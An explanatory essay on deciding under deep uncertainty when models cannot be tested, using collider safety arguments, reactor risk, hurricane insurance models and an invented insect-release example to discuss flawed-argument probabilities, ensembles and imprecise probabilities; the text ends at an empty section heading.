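# Acting under deep uncertainty when a model's correctness cannot be tested

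## What it means to act on a model that cannot be tested

Most large decisions rest on a model, meaning a description of some domain that assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each option. A flood authority uses one to estimate how often a river will top a dike of a given height, and a life insurer uses one in the form of a mortality table. People can usually check such a model before they stake much on it, by comparing its past forecasts with what happened or by running a trial.

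Some decisions must be made without testing whether the model behind them is correct, and a mistake may cause a catastrophe, meaning a very large loss that cannot be repaired. Philosophers and economists study such choices as part of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally among options. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) notes that engineers and policy analysts have developed a second body of work on them, largely unnoticed by the theorists. The usual examples in that work are climate change adaptation, defence, infrastructure planning and the regulation of new technologies.

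### Why some models escape testing

Engineers can build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine and fix what goes wrong with it, but nobody builds a trial version of the Aswan Dam. Weinberg (1972) draws this contrast in *Science and Trans-Science*. He was a physicist who took most of his examples from nuclear reactors, and he coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

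One of Weinberg's cases is a catastrophic reactor accident, which at the time had never happened at a civilian power station. Engineers could still calculate its probability. They drew up accident trees, in which each branch starts with the failure of one component. They had good statistics for many components because they had tested parts such as control-rod bearings and transistors individually. The total might come to one accident in ten million years of reactor operation. Weinberg wrote that checking this figure directly would require running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, if the figure were exactly right, the expected number of accidents would be only one, and there would be a 37% chance of seeing none. He also worried that nobody can prove that the tree includes every way for a reactor to fail, a problem that running more reactors would not solve.

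Other models cannot be tested because the case at hand lies far outside the data. Experiments on mice at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. Regulators cared about doses near 150 millirems, about two hundred times smaller. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, the mutation rate rises by half a per cent at that level, and confirming the rise at the usual 95% confidence level would take about eight billion mice. Weinberg added that indirect evidence pointed to a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. A purely quadratic curve through the same doubling dose would put the rise at 0.0025%, so two models that agree at the doubling dose can differ two-hundredfold at the doses regulators care about.

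An event may also happen only once, which makes a model of it hard to test unless the model has already succeeded with similar events. Each solar eclipse happens once, but nobody doubts the forecast, because the same model has correctly predicted all the earlier ones. President Kennedy had no such record to draw on during the Cuban missile crisis, when he had to estimate how one man, Nikita Khrushchev, would respond. Statistics about the average behaviour of large groups were little help.

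In the last kind of case, the test itself could kill the people running it. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists had to argue on paper that its collisions would not produce something that could destroy the Earth, because if the direct experiment had gone badly, no one would have survived to learn the result.

Whether a model can be tested is therefore a matter of degree, and the answer sometimes changes over time. A letter to the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, criticized Weinberg for mixing questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Waiting for research makes sense only for the second kind. Untestable models are common. Practically all models in policy analysis extrapolate beyond known situations, according to *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003).

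### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

"We are not sure" can mean several things, which an experiment with decks of cards can distinguish. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), Aydogan, Berger and colleagues offered 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan a series of draws, each worth €20 or nothing depending on the colour of the card.

In the simplest case half the cards are black and half are red. The player does not know which card will come up but knows the odds exactly. This is risk in the technical sense: uncertainty about the outcome when the probabilities are known. (The word also keeps its everyday meaning, a chance of harm, in phrases like "catastrophic risk".)

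Another deck contains either 25% or 75% black cards, and the player has no information about which is more likely. The player faces ambiguity, because one of two stated models of the deck is correct and the player does not know which. Many economists use "ambiguity" more loosely, for any situation with unknown probabilities.

For another deck, the experimenters said only that it probably matched one of the two descriptions, with a chance of at least 50%, and that it might have some other composition. The correct model may therefore be missing from the list. If none of the stated models is correct, the decision maker faces misspecification.

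On average, the students gave up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and a further 5.3% to avoid possible misspecification, or about 84 cents and 53 cents on an expected €10. A follow-up with risk professionals found broadly similar results. These findings don't establish whether people are right to make this trade-off.

In real problems, models are usually misspecified. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) points out that formal treatments often assume the correct model is on the decision maker's list, although every model is a simplification and so wrong in some respect. It is more useful to ask whether a model is wrong in a way that matters. The paper quotes the statistician George Box, who thought it "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". Serious errors in a model of a deck of cards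 could be found by turning the cards over, but in the problems that *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) addresses, the quantities that distinguish one model from another "remain hidden forever".

### Levels of uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. He thought uncertainty could be measured when a case belonged to a group of similar cases. An insurer cannot say whose house will burn down, but it knows roughly how many will, and it removes most of the uncertainty by pooling the houses. Knight therefore called measurable uncertainty "not in effect an uncertainty at all". When a situation is nearly unique, there is no such group to pool. He thought people seldom face a choice as a wholly isolated case, because gains and losses over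 a lifetime partly cancel. The one exception he allowed was a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life.

In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave decision theory its standard three-way division into certainty, risk and uncertainty. Walker and colleagues later split the bottom of the scale more finely. The schemes line up roughly like this:

| What the decision maker knows | Knight | Luce and Raiffa | Walker and colleagues |
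|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome each option will bring | – | certainty | determinism |
| The probability of each outcome | risk | risk | statistical uncertainty |
| The possible outcomes, but not their probabilities | uncertainty | uncertainty | scenario uncertainty |
| Only that the mechanism is poorly understood | uncertainty | – | recognised ignorance |
| Not even that something is missing | – | – | total ignorance |

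Out of habit, an analyst can easily report only statistical uncertainty, using error bars and confidence intervals. Walker and colleagues warn that anyone who does this has tacitly assumed that the model's equations are reasonably good and that the data behind it resemble the case at hand. Both assumptions are in doubt when the model cannot be tested.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out that the ladder also has a gap. Sometimes the evidence is too weak to support an exact probability but good enough to support a range, say between 0.1% and 2%. They suggest adding a rung for such cases between statistical and scenario uncertainty. They are less sure where to put unawareness, which means not having thought of a relevant possibility, though it seems to belong somewhere near the bottom.

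RAND, the American research organisation where one of the field's main methods began, defines deep uncertainty in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on any one of three things: the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. Uncertainty can therefore be deep even when all parties are privately certain but disagree with each other, or when they accept the same facts but disagree about values.

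### Expected utility and the release example

The orthodox way to choose under uncertainty starts with a table. The options are the rows, the possible states of the world are the columns, and each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. The decision maker gives every state a probability and every outcome a number, its utility, for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

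expected utility of an option = sum over all states of (probability of the state × utility of the option's outcome in that state)

The orthodox rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value. Helgeson illustrates the table with roulette. A European wheel has 37 slots, and a bet of 1 on thirteen wins 35 if the ball lands there and loses the 1 otherwise. The bet's expected value is (1/37 × 35) + (36/37 × −1), or about −0.03. Not betting is worth 0, so a gambler who cares only about the money should not bet. Anyone who doubts the 1/37 can test it by recording where the ball lands over a few evenings.

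In an invented case with invented numbers, an agency can release an altered insect into the wild, run a contained pilot, or do neither. Release has a value of 100 if the insect is harmless and −10,000 if it is harmful, which would be a catastrophe. The agency's main model puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, while a rival model that competent scientists also defend puts it at 2%.

| Option | Value if harmless | Value if harmful | Expected utility, main model | Expected utility, rival model |
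|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −10,000 | 89.9 | −102 |
| Contained pilot | 60 | −500 | 59.44 | 48.8 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the main model, the expected value of release is (0.999 × 100) + (0.001 × −10,000) = 89.9. On the rival model it is 98 − 200 = −102. Release is therefore the best of the three options on the main model and the worst on the rival, even though the insect is very probably harmless on both. This reversal comes entirely from a difference of 1.9 percentage points in the estimated chance of harm. Release beats the pilot only if that chance is below about 0.42%, which lies between the two estimates.

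The agency could keep the orthodox rule by assigning each model a probability. It should then release the insect if it thinks the rival model has less than about a 17% chance of being correct, and otherwise run the pilot. But no experiment can establish whether the chance is below 17% either. One harmless release would be almost no evidence against the rival model, since a release has a 98% chance of being harmless even if that model is correct. It would take about 150 harmless releases in a row to make the rival model doubtful (if it were correct, such a run would have about a 5% chance), and the first harmful release would be the catastrophe itself. A pilot in containment may teach the agency something, though it cannot fully show how the insect fares in the open.

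Besides this ambiguity, both models might leave out some route by which the insect does damage. The true chance of harm could then be above 2%, and no weighting of the two models would reveal it. People could also dispute the values. Someone who put the harm at −2,000 and kept the other entries the same would favour release on either model.

The agency first has to judge how far it can trust a calculated figure like 0.1%, and then state what it does not know. It can then choose a rule for comparing the options, allow for both models being wrong, test its plans against many possible futures, limit the chance of catastrophe and consider acting in stages. Finally, it has to consider who bears the risk, whose advice to take, and when to ask, act alone or hold back.

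## Judging how far a calculated risk can be trusted

A safety report on a new technology might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but the chance that its writers made a serious mistake is probably much greater. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out what a reader of such a report should believe. The three wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in the year the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

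### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. X can happen with the argument sound, as a piece of very bad luck, or it can happen with the argument unsound. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to the total. Each is the chance of being in that case multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in it:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

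The upright bar means "given". The report's one in a billion is P(X|A), but the decision maker needs P(X). Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and that even with a flaw the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so shrinking the report's own number further would hardly help. Experts who declare a catastrophe impossible set P(X|A) at zero, and that leaves the second term where it was.

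The correction matters much less when the reported probability isn't tiny. In the release example, the main model gives a 0.1% chance of harm, and the pilot becomes the better choice once that chance passes about 0.42%. If the model had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the total chance of harm would be only about 0.2%, even if a flaw made harm certain. But a model of an insect that nobody has released is probably less reliable than that. If a flaw in the main model meant a 10% chance of harm, the pilot would be the better choice once the chance of a flaw passed just over 3%.

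### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues first used retractions to estimate P(not A) roughly. Journals had retracted about 0.006% of the papers in a large biomedical database, and a statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so they treated this rate as a lower bound, though they acknowledged that physics may be less prone to error than medicine.

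They then split the argument into parts that can fail separately. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer starts from a general theory, such as Newtonian mechanics. The astronomer uses it to build a model of this particular asteroid, with its position, speed and mass and a decision about which other planets to ignore, and finally does the calculation. (What a decision maker calls "the model" usually contains all of this.) If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

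P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The theory is called "adequate" rather than "true" because a strictly false theory, such as Newton's, can still be good enough for most asteroids. P(C) is unconditional because the arithmetic can be right or wrong whether or not the physics is adequate.

Calculation errors are the easiest to count. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results had flaws, mostly from rounding and copying, and audits found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets. Ord and colleagues guessed from the hospital data that one in a thousand is a reasonable error rate for a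 simple calculation. Drug charts are thin evidence for such a general estimate, and all these figures date from before 2009.

The Los Alamos designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were capable physicists who knew the work was dangerous, so care and talent evidently don't rule out this kind of mistake.

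Theories fail more rarely, and their failures are harder to foresee. Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat through the Earth to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Ord and colleagues attribute his error to radioactive heating. A geologist who left out that heating today would have a bad model, but nobody in Kelvin's time knew that radioactivity existed, and rechecking his sums would not have revealed the omission.

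### The strangelet argument

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their test case because physicists had published the safety arguments in unusual detail. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it would make strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks along with the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract and absorb a nucleus, then keep absorbing nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Theorists thought this very unlikely but could not rule it out from theory alone.

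The laboratory's safety report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, cited natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, argued that the Moon's survival might not show that a collider is safe. A strangelet, or small piece of strange matter, made on the Moon might move at nearly the speed of light and break up in its first collision, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest and survive.

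One estimate of the risk from RHIC uses the rare occasions when two cosmic rays of similar energy collide head-on in space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, the slow ones would drift through the gas between the stars, end up inside newly forming stars, and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers know roughly how often supernovae happen, and they would notice if strangelets raised that rate by more than half. The chance of a dangerous strangelet is therefore below one in ten billion billion per collision. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so the annual risk is below one in 500 million.

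Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The overall risk could then stay near one in 500 million only if the chance of disaster given an error were below about one in 1.5 million. Support for so low a number would have to come from the separate theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist, not from the 30 steps.

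*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found a way the argument could fail. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, one made at RHIC could still do its damage, but almost none made in space would survive long enough to leave a trace astronomers could see.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also found plain misstatements. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a limit of one in 500 million per year is compatible with a high chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that period. The Brookhaven physicists had described a bound of roughly one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent objected, but by his account the US government had authorised the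 experiment partly on the strength of the original version. (Kent made a slip too. In 2015 he corrected one of the bounds he had quoted, which he had accidentally doubled.)

None of this means that RHIC is dangerous. Kent stressed that the published figures were upper limits, not estimates, and that all the evidence is consistent with a true risk of zero.

### A flaw that went unnoticed for five years

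Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) pointed out a different problem with reasoning from survival. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same unbroken history whether planet-destroying catastrophes were very rare or quite common. The Earth's long survival is therefore poor evidence that they are rare.

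The survival of other planets and of old stars is better evidence, except in the case of vacuum decay, in which a collision tips space into a lower-energy state. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom argued from the Earth's age instead. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such natural catastrophes strike a given planet less than once in a billion years. The Brookhaven physicists had estimated that equivalent collisions occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as in accelerators. Together, the two estimates put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

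Kent then found a mistake in the correction. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, he argued that if planets face a constant danger once they have formed, a late planet is as likely as an early one to last long enough for observers to appear, so its formation date reveals nothing about the danger. The correction therefore works only for disasters that can destroy a region before its planets form. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for pointing out loopholes and use the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. Kent also objected that the factor of a thousand drops to ten under the Brookhaven paper's most conservative assumptions, which would undermine the one-in-a-trillion figure.

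That makes several errors in a handful of papers by able people who were trying hard to be right. The sample is small and hand-picked, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw looks too low for this literature.

### Black holes and the 0.15% bound

The argument that colliders would not make dangerous black holes changed even more often. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces the changes. Physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once by Hawking radiation. Most physicists accept that this process occurs, but no experiment had confirmed it, and in 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work.

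The result was a paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They reviewed the reasons for expecting evaporation, which they found very strong, and then assumed for the sake of argument that black holes are stable. Most would start out electrically charged. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so if they were harmful, the damage would already have happened. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating, but discharge depends on much the same quantum effects as evaporation.

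The LHC can make black holes only if space has extra dimensions. If it did make them, how fast they grew would depend on the distance beyond which gravity behaves in the ordinary way. If that distance is under about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is over about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs, which are dense enough to trap them, and the black holes would have destroyed those stars before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance.

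Ord and colleagues presented this as a good way to build a safety argument, since each layer still gives some assurance if an earlier one fails. How much the layering helps depends on whether the layers would fail together. Three independent arguments that each have a 1% chance of failing will all fail one time in a million. If there is also a one in a thousand chance of a mistake common to all three, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a thousand. Kent had warned of this problem in the case of RHIC, where the astronomical limits and the theoretical arguments shared some assumptions. For black holes, the dependence helps. If quantum theory is wrong in a way that prevents them from evaporating, they probably can't lose their charge either, and the Earth and the Sun have already survived charged black holes.

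Even so, Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC should go ahead on that safety case alone. Their calculation runs as follows:

- Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time.
- If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015.
- If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001, or about 0.15%.

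They thought that claiming such a low value without a substantial argument was too bold. The numbers were illustrative and in some ways favored the LHC, because they left out all future generations and used a lower chance of a flaw than the RHIC record suggests.

This part of the paper seems most open to dispute. A mistake in the white dwarf calculation would not create extra dimensions or stop black holes from evaporating. The Earth would be in danger only if those conditions also held, and 0.15% is not obviously too low a probability for the combination. Ord and colleagues could answer that "not A" means the failure of the whole layered argument, including the physics. But then one in 10,000 may well be too high for P(not A). An analyst has to decide what counts as a flaw and use the same definition to estimate both probabilities.

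The official assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), found no danger, and the LHC went ahead. The LHC's safety case doesn't automatically carry over to a more powerful machine. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) redid the black hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy and added astronomical sources that nobody had considered before. Johnson applies the point about flawed arguments to law. He argues that when experts calculate a very small probability of disaster, a court should not base its decision on that number, because the chance of an error in deriving it is many times greater than the number itself.

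### Objections to the method

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an unreliable calculation could overstate a risk as well as understate it. But a reported figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any value of P(X|not A) raises the total. The effect is less lopsided for the insect, because a flawed main model might have overstated the harm, and a probability of 0.1% has some room to fall.

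The complaint that nobody can estimate P(X|not A) is harder to answer. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" of its value at the LHC. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about advanced AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, replies that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities taken from experts' qualitative judgements. When doing nothing is one of the options, they have nothing better to use. That is a fair defence of using rough numbers, but it does not make them accurate, and some philosophers would refuse to give a single number here. The formula is easier to trust when people run it backwards, as in the 0.15% calculation. They work out how small P(X|not A) would have to be for the project to be acceptable, then ask whether anyone can defend a value that small.

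Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, because there is no plausible mechanism either way, so the expected losses cancel. A collider or an altered insect is different because someone has described how it could do harm. But an analyst who counts remote harms has to count remote benefits too, and Kent noted that collider research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. There is a separate dispute about how much weight to give a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

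The argument also applies to itself. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the probability in their example becomes (0.9 × one in a billion) + (0.1 × one in a million), or about one in ten million. This is still a hundred times the reported figure, so even heavy doubt about the method reduces the correction only from a thousandfold to a hundredfold.

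### Partial checks

When nobody can test a model's main prediction, people can still test related ones. Ord and colleagues suggest looking at smaller and more common events. For instance, a model of reactor meltdowns should also predict the right frequency of minor leaks. Ellis and colleagues had such a check for the LHC. Measurements at RHIC matched simple models of how heavy-ion collisions produce particles, and according to those models, strangelets are very unlikely to form. The agency in the release example could test whether its main model correctly predicts how fast the insects breed and spread in a contained pilot. A wrong prediction would be strong evidence against the model, but a correct one would be weaker evidence in its favor because the pilot is contained.

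Replication, in which other people redo the calculation from the start, is good at catching slips like the one that lost the Mars spacecraft. It would not have helped with Castle Bravo if the second team had also left out lithium-7. To catch a shared omission, someone has to derive the answer from a different model or, preferably, a different theory.

Ord and colleagues also recommend dividing the experts into a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real. The two teams then criticize each other's work over repeated rounds. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had called for a devil's advocate because scientists normally drop ideas that have a 1% chance of being right, while here even a one in a million chance of error is alarming. The LHC had nothing like a red team in 2008, when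 all five members of its safety group came from CERN's Theory Division, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes.

Ord and colleagues think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They give no data for this, and the LHC provides a counterexample. One of its magnet units burst in a 2007 test because the designers had missed a simple balance of forces. According to Johnson, four engineering reviews had missed it too, which can happen when reviewers all look at a design in the same way.

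### When similar models agree

A group of models can share an error, just as a group of reviewers can. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) distinguishes "weather-like" tasks from "climate-like" ones. A weather forecaster makes a new forecast every few hours and soon learns when the model goes wrong. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may arrive long after the model has gone out of use. Modellers then often run several models and treat the spread of results as if it were a probability distribution.

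A starting measurement is a number, so running a model from many nearby values covers uncertainty about it fairly well. Uncertainty about the model's structure is harder to cover. In a draft of their paper, Thompson and Smith point out that there are infinitely many possible structures, and that systematic variations on one original cannot represent them. In chaotic systems, even a slight error in the equations can eventually produce badly wrong probabilities.

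Agreement among similar models is therefore weak evidence, because they would also agree if they had all left out the same thing. Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, many central banks used a family of economic models with no financial sector. Thompson and Smith suggest that this may have made a banking collapse impossible inside the models. A central bank that compared its forecasts with those of others using such models would have found nothing wrong. In the release example, ten variants of the main model that all put the risk of harm near 0.1% should barely reassure the agency if all ten use breeding rates from the same cage experiment.

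For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith propose that experts state how far they trust the models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did in 2013. In 90% of its model simulations, the global temperature in 2100 fell within a certain range. The panel's experts, many of whom had worked on those models, judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling within that range. The insect agency could likewise ask its modellers how likely the insect is to behave in a way that none of their variants can produce. If they said 4%, and such behaviour did harm one time in ten, the total chance of harm would be about 0.5%, and the agency should run the pilot.

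## Stating what is not known

If the agency in the release example gives its main model a 90% chance of being correct and the rival model a 10% chance, it can average their estimates of harm:

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 2%) = 0.29%

At 0.29%, release has an expected utility of 70.7 and the pilot 58.4, so the agency should release the insect. It could instead keep both estimates, 0.1% and 2%, as a set of probabilities, because the evidence does not single out one. Since the two estimates favour different options, the agency would also need a rule for making a choice based on the set.

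### The case for a set

An average doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another, which may be biased, has never been tossed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses coins like these to distinguish the balance of evidence, which favours neither side in either case, from its weight, which is much greater for the first coin. Someone who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 50% for both coins, but someone who can give a set of probabilities may say 50% for the first and everything from 0% to 100% for the second. Similarly, a 0.29% chance of harm could come from 29 disasters in 10,000 past releases, or from blending two opinions about an insect that nobody has released.

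In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against representing beliefs with sets of probabilities, and quotes several defenders of the practice. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that on some evidence a numerically exact judgement would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley thought that where there is little evidence, beliefs should be indeterminate "to reflect the lack of information". The philosopher James Joyce called imprecise probabilities "the proper response to unspecific evidence". All three are making a point about the evidence, not about human limitations. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. More computing power would not show whether the chance that toothpaste comes next is 18% or 54%.

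When there is no reason to favour one possibility over another, a common fallback is to give them all equal probability. The probabilities then depend on how someone lists the possibilities. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes an urn of marbles whose colours are unknown. The chance of drawing a black marble is one in two if the possibilities are "black" and "not black", but one in eleven if they are the colours named by the eleven basic colour words of English.

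### The case for one number

Bayesians represent a person's beliefs by a single probability function and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. They can reply that this function distinguishes the agency's 0.29% from the same figure based on 10,000 past releases, because it also determines how the estimate would change with new evidence. Suppose a neighbouring country releases the insect and it does harm. The agency's probability for the rival model should rise from 10% to 0.2 ÷ 0.29, or about 69%, and its estimate of harm from the next release should rise to about 1.4%. If the 0.29% had come from 10,000 past releases, one more harmful release would hardly change it.

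The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but notes that it does not justify preferring a bet on the well-tested coin. An orthodox Bayesian would answer that this preference is a mistake, because a single bet at the same odds is worth the same on either coin if each has a 50% chance of winning. This is the main disagreement between the two camps, and examples with coins are unlikely to resolve it.

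Elga objects that people who hold sets of probabilities may turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. He claims that a perfectly rational person has a single probability, but not that the evidence always determines which one. On his view, two agencies with the same files could therefore report 0.29% and 0.6% without either being irrational. But the agency that reported 0.29% should release the insect, and the one that reported 0.6% should run the pilot. A minister who saw only one of the reports would not know that the decision depended on which agency had written it.

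### Averaging over models by weight

Averaging models is most convincing when they can be weighted by past performance. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* examines this practice among insurers who cover hurricane damage in the United States. One leading modelling firm combines 13 models, some of which contradict each other. Some assume that the Atlantic will eventually return to a quieter phase like that of the 1970s and 1980s. Others assume that volcanic particles in the air were the main cause of the quiet years, and predict no such return. The firm scores the models on past hurricane activity and takes a weighted average.

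The standard historical database has about 300 storms, a third of them major, and at most 120 years of the record are usable. Yet the British regulator requires insurers to hold a portfolio that would bankrupt them no more than once in 200 years. The choice of scoring rule also affects the weights, and experts disagree about which rule to use. The popular Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The two insect models would score 0.000001 and 0.0004 after a harmless release, which barely separates them even though one of them puts the risk twenty times higher.

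Some underwriters double the average because they distrust it, but they have no principled reason for choosing a factor of two. The insect agency is worse off because it has no past releases to score. The 10% probability it gives the rival model is only an opinion, and it is not far below the 17% at which the pilot becomes the better choice.

### How to build a set

The first step is to list the models that competent people defend. The next is to bound the estimates, and logic sometimes supplies the bounds. Suppose the insect does harm only if it both spreads beyond the target region, which has a 5% chance, and displaces a native pollinator, which has a 2% chance. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, but that is correct only if the two events are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the most that follows is

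max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

which puts the chance of harm anywhere from 0 to 2%. The upper figure is correct if the insect never displaces the pollinator without also spreading. The agency's two models could differ in just this way.

Some bounds deserve more trust than others, and the economist Brian Hill and the philosopher Richard Bradley have developed a method called the confidence approach that records the difference. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) illustrates the need for it with the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 3°C. It had high confidence that the true value was virtually certain to be above 1.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very likely to be below 5°C. The panel was therefore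 less confident in the upper bound, which matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe.

In the confidence approach, the decision maker nests probability ranges inside one another. They should have at least as much confidence in a wide range as in any narrower range within it. They then judge how much is at stake and how much confidence those stakes require. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, states the underlying principle that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it can play a role in the decision.

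An example in the hurricane paper uses ten invented models. An insurer sells one policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in a given year.

1. The best-scoring model puts the probability at 0.70%, and the other nine range from 0.61% to 0.92%. Their weighted average is 0.72%.
2. The insurer starts from 0.70% and widens the range by adding the models one at a time.
3. It sorts the ranges into levels and uses the narrowest at each level. These are 0.70% for low confidence, 0.68–0.76% for medium and 0.61–0.91% for high.
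4. It judges the stakes to be moderately high, since the firm could fail but nobody would die, and decides that medium confidence is enough.
5. It prices the policy at the worst value in that range, 0.76%. With $5,000 for the cost of capital, the minimum premium is $5,760.

Using the models' average probability would give a premium of $5,720, and doubling that probability would give $6,440. The paper calls the doubling unjustified caution, but a lower premium isn't necessarily a better one. If all ten models have left out the same thing, the real probability could be 1.4%, and the underwriter who doubled the average would have been about right. The method does produce a record that others can challenge. For example, an outsider can see that the insurer moved a level boundary so that the decision wouldn't rest on a model built for a different region.

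For the insect, the agency might give 0.1% low confidence and the range from 0.1% to 2% medium confidence. It might reserve high confidence for a range of 0 to 5%, to allow for harms that neither model includes. The 5% is a judgement, but the agency can check whether it matters. The pilot is better than declining unless the chance of harm exceeds about 10.7%, so raising the upper bound from 5% to 8% wouldn't change that comparison. Declining remains an option only if someone can defend a bound above 10.7%. Otherwise the choice is between release and the pilot, and the range doesn't determine which is better, because it includes values both below and above 0.42%, the chance of harm above which the pilot is better than release.

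### When the set is too narrow

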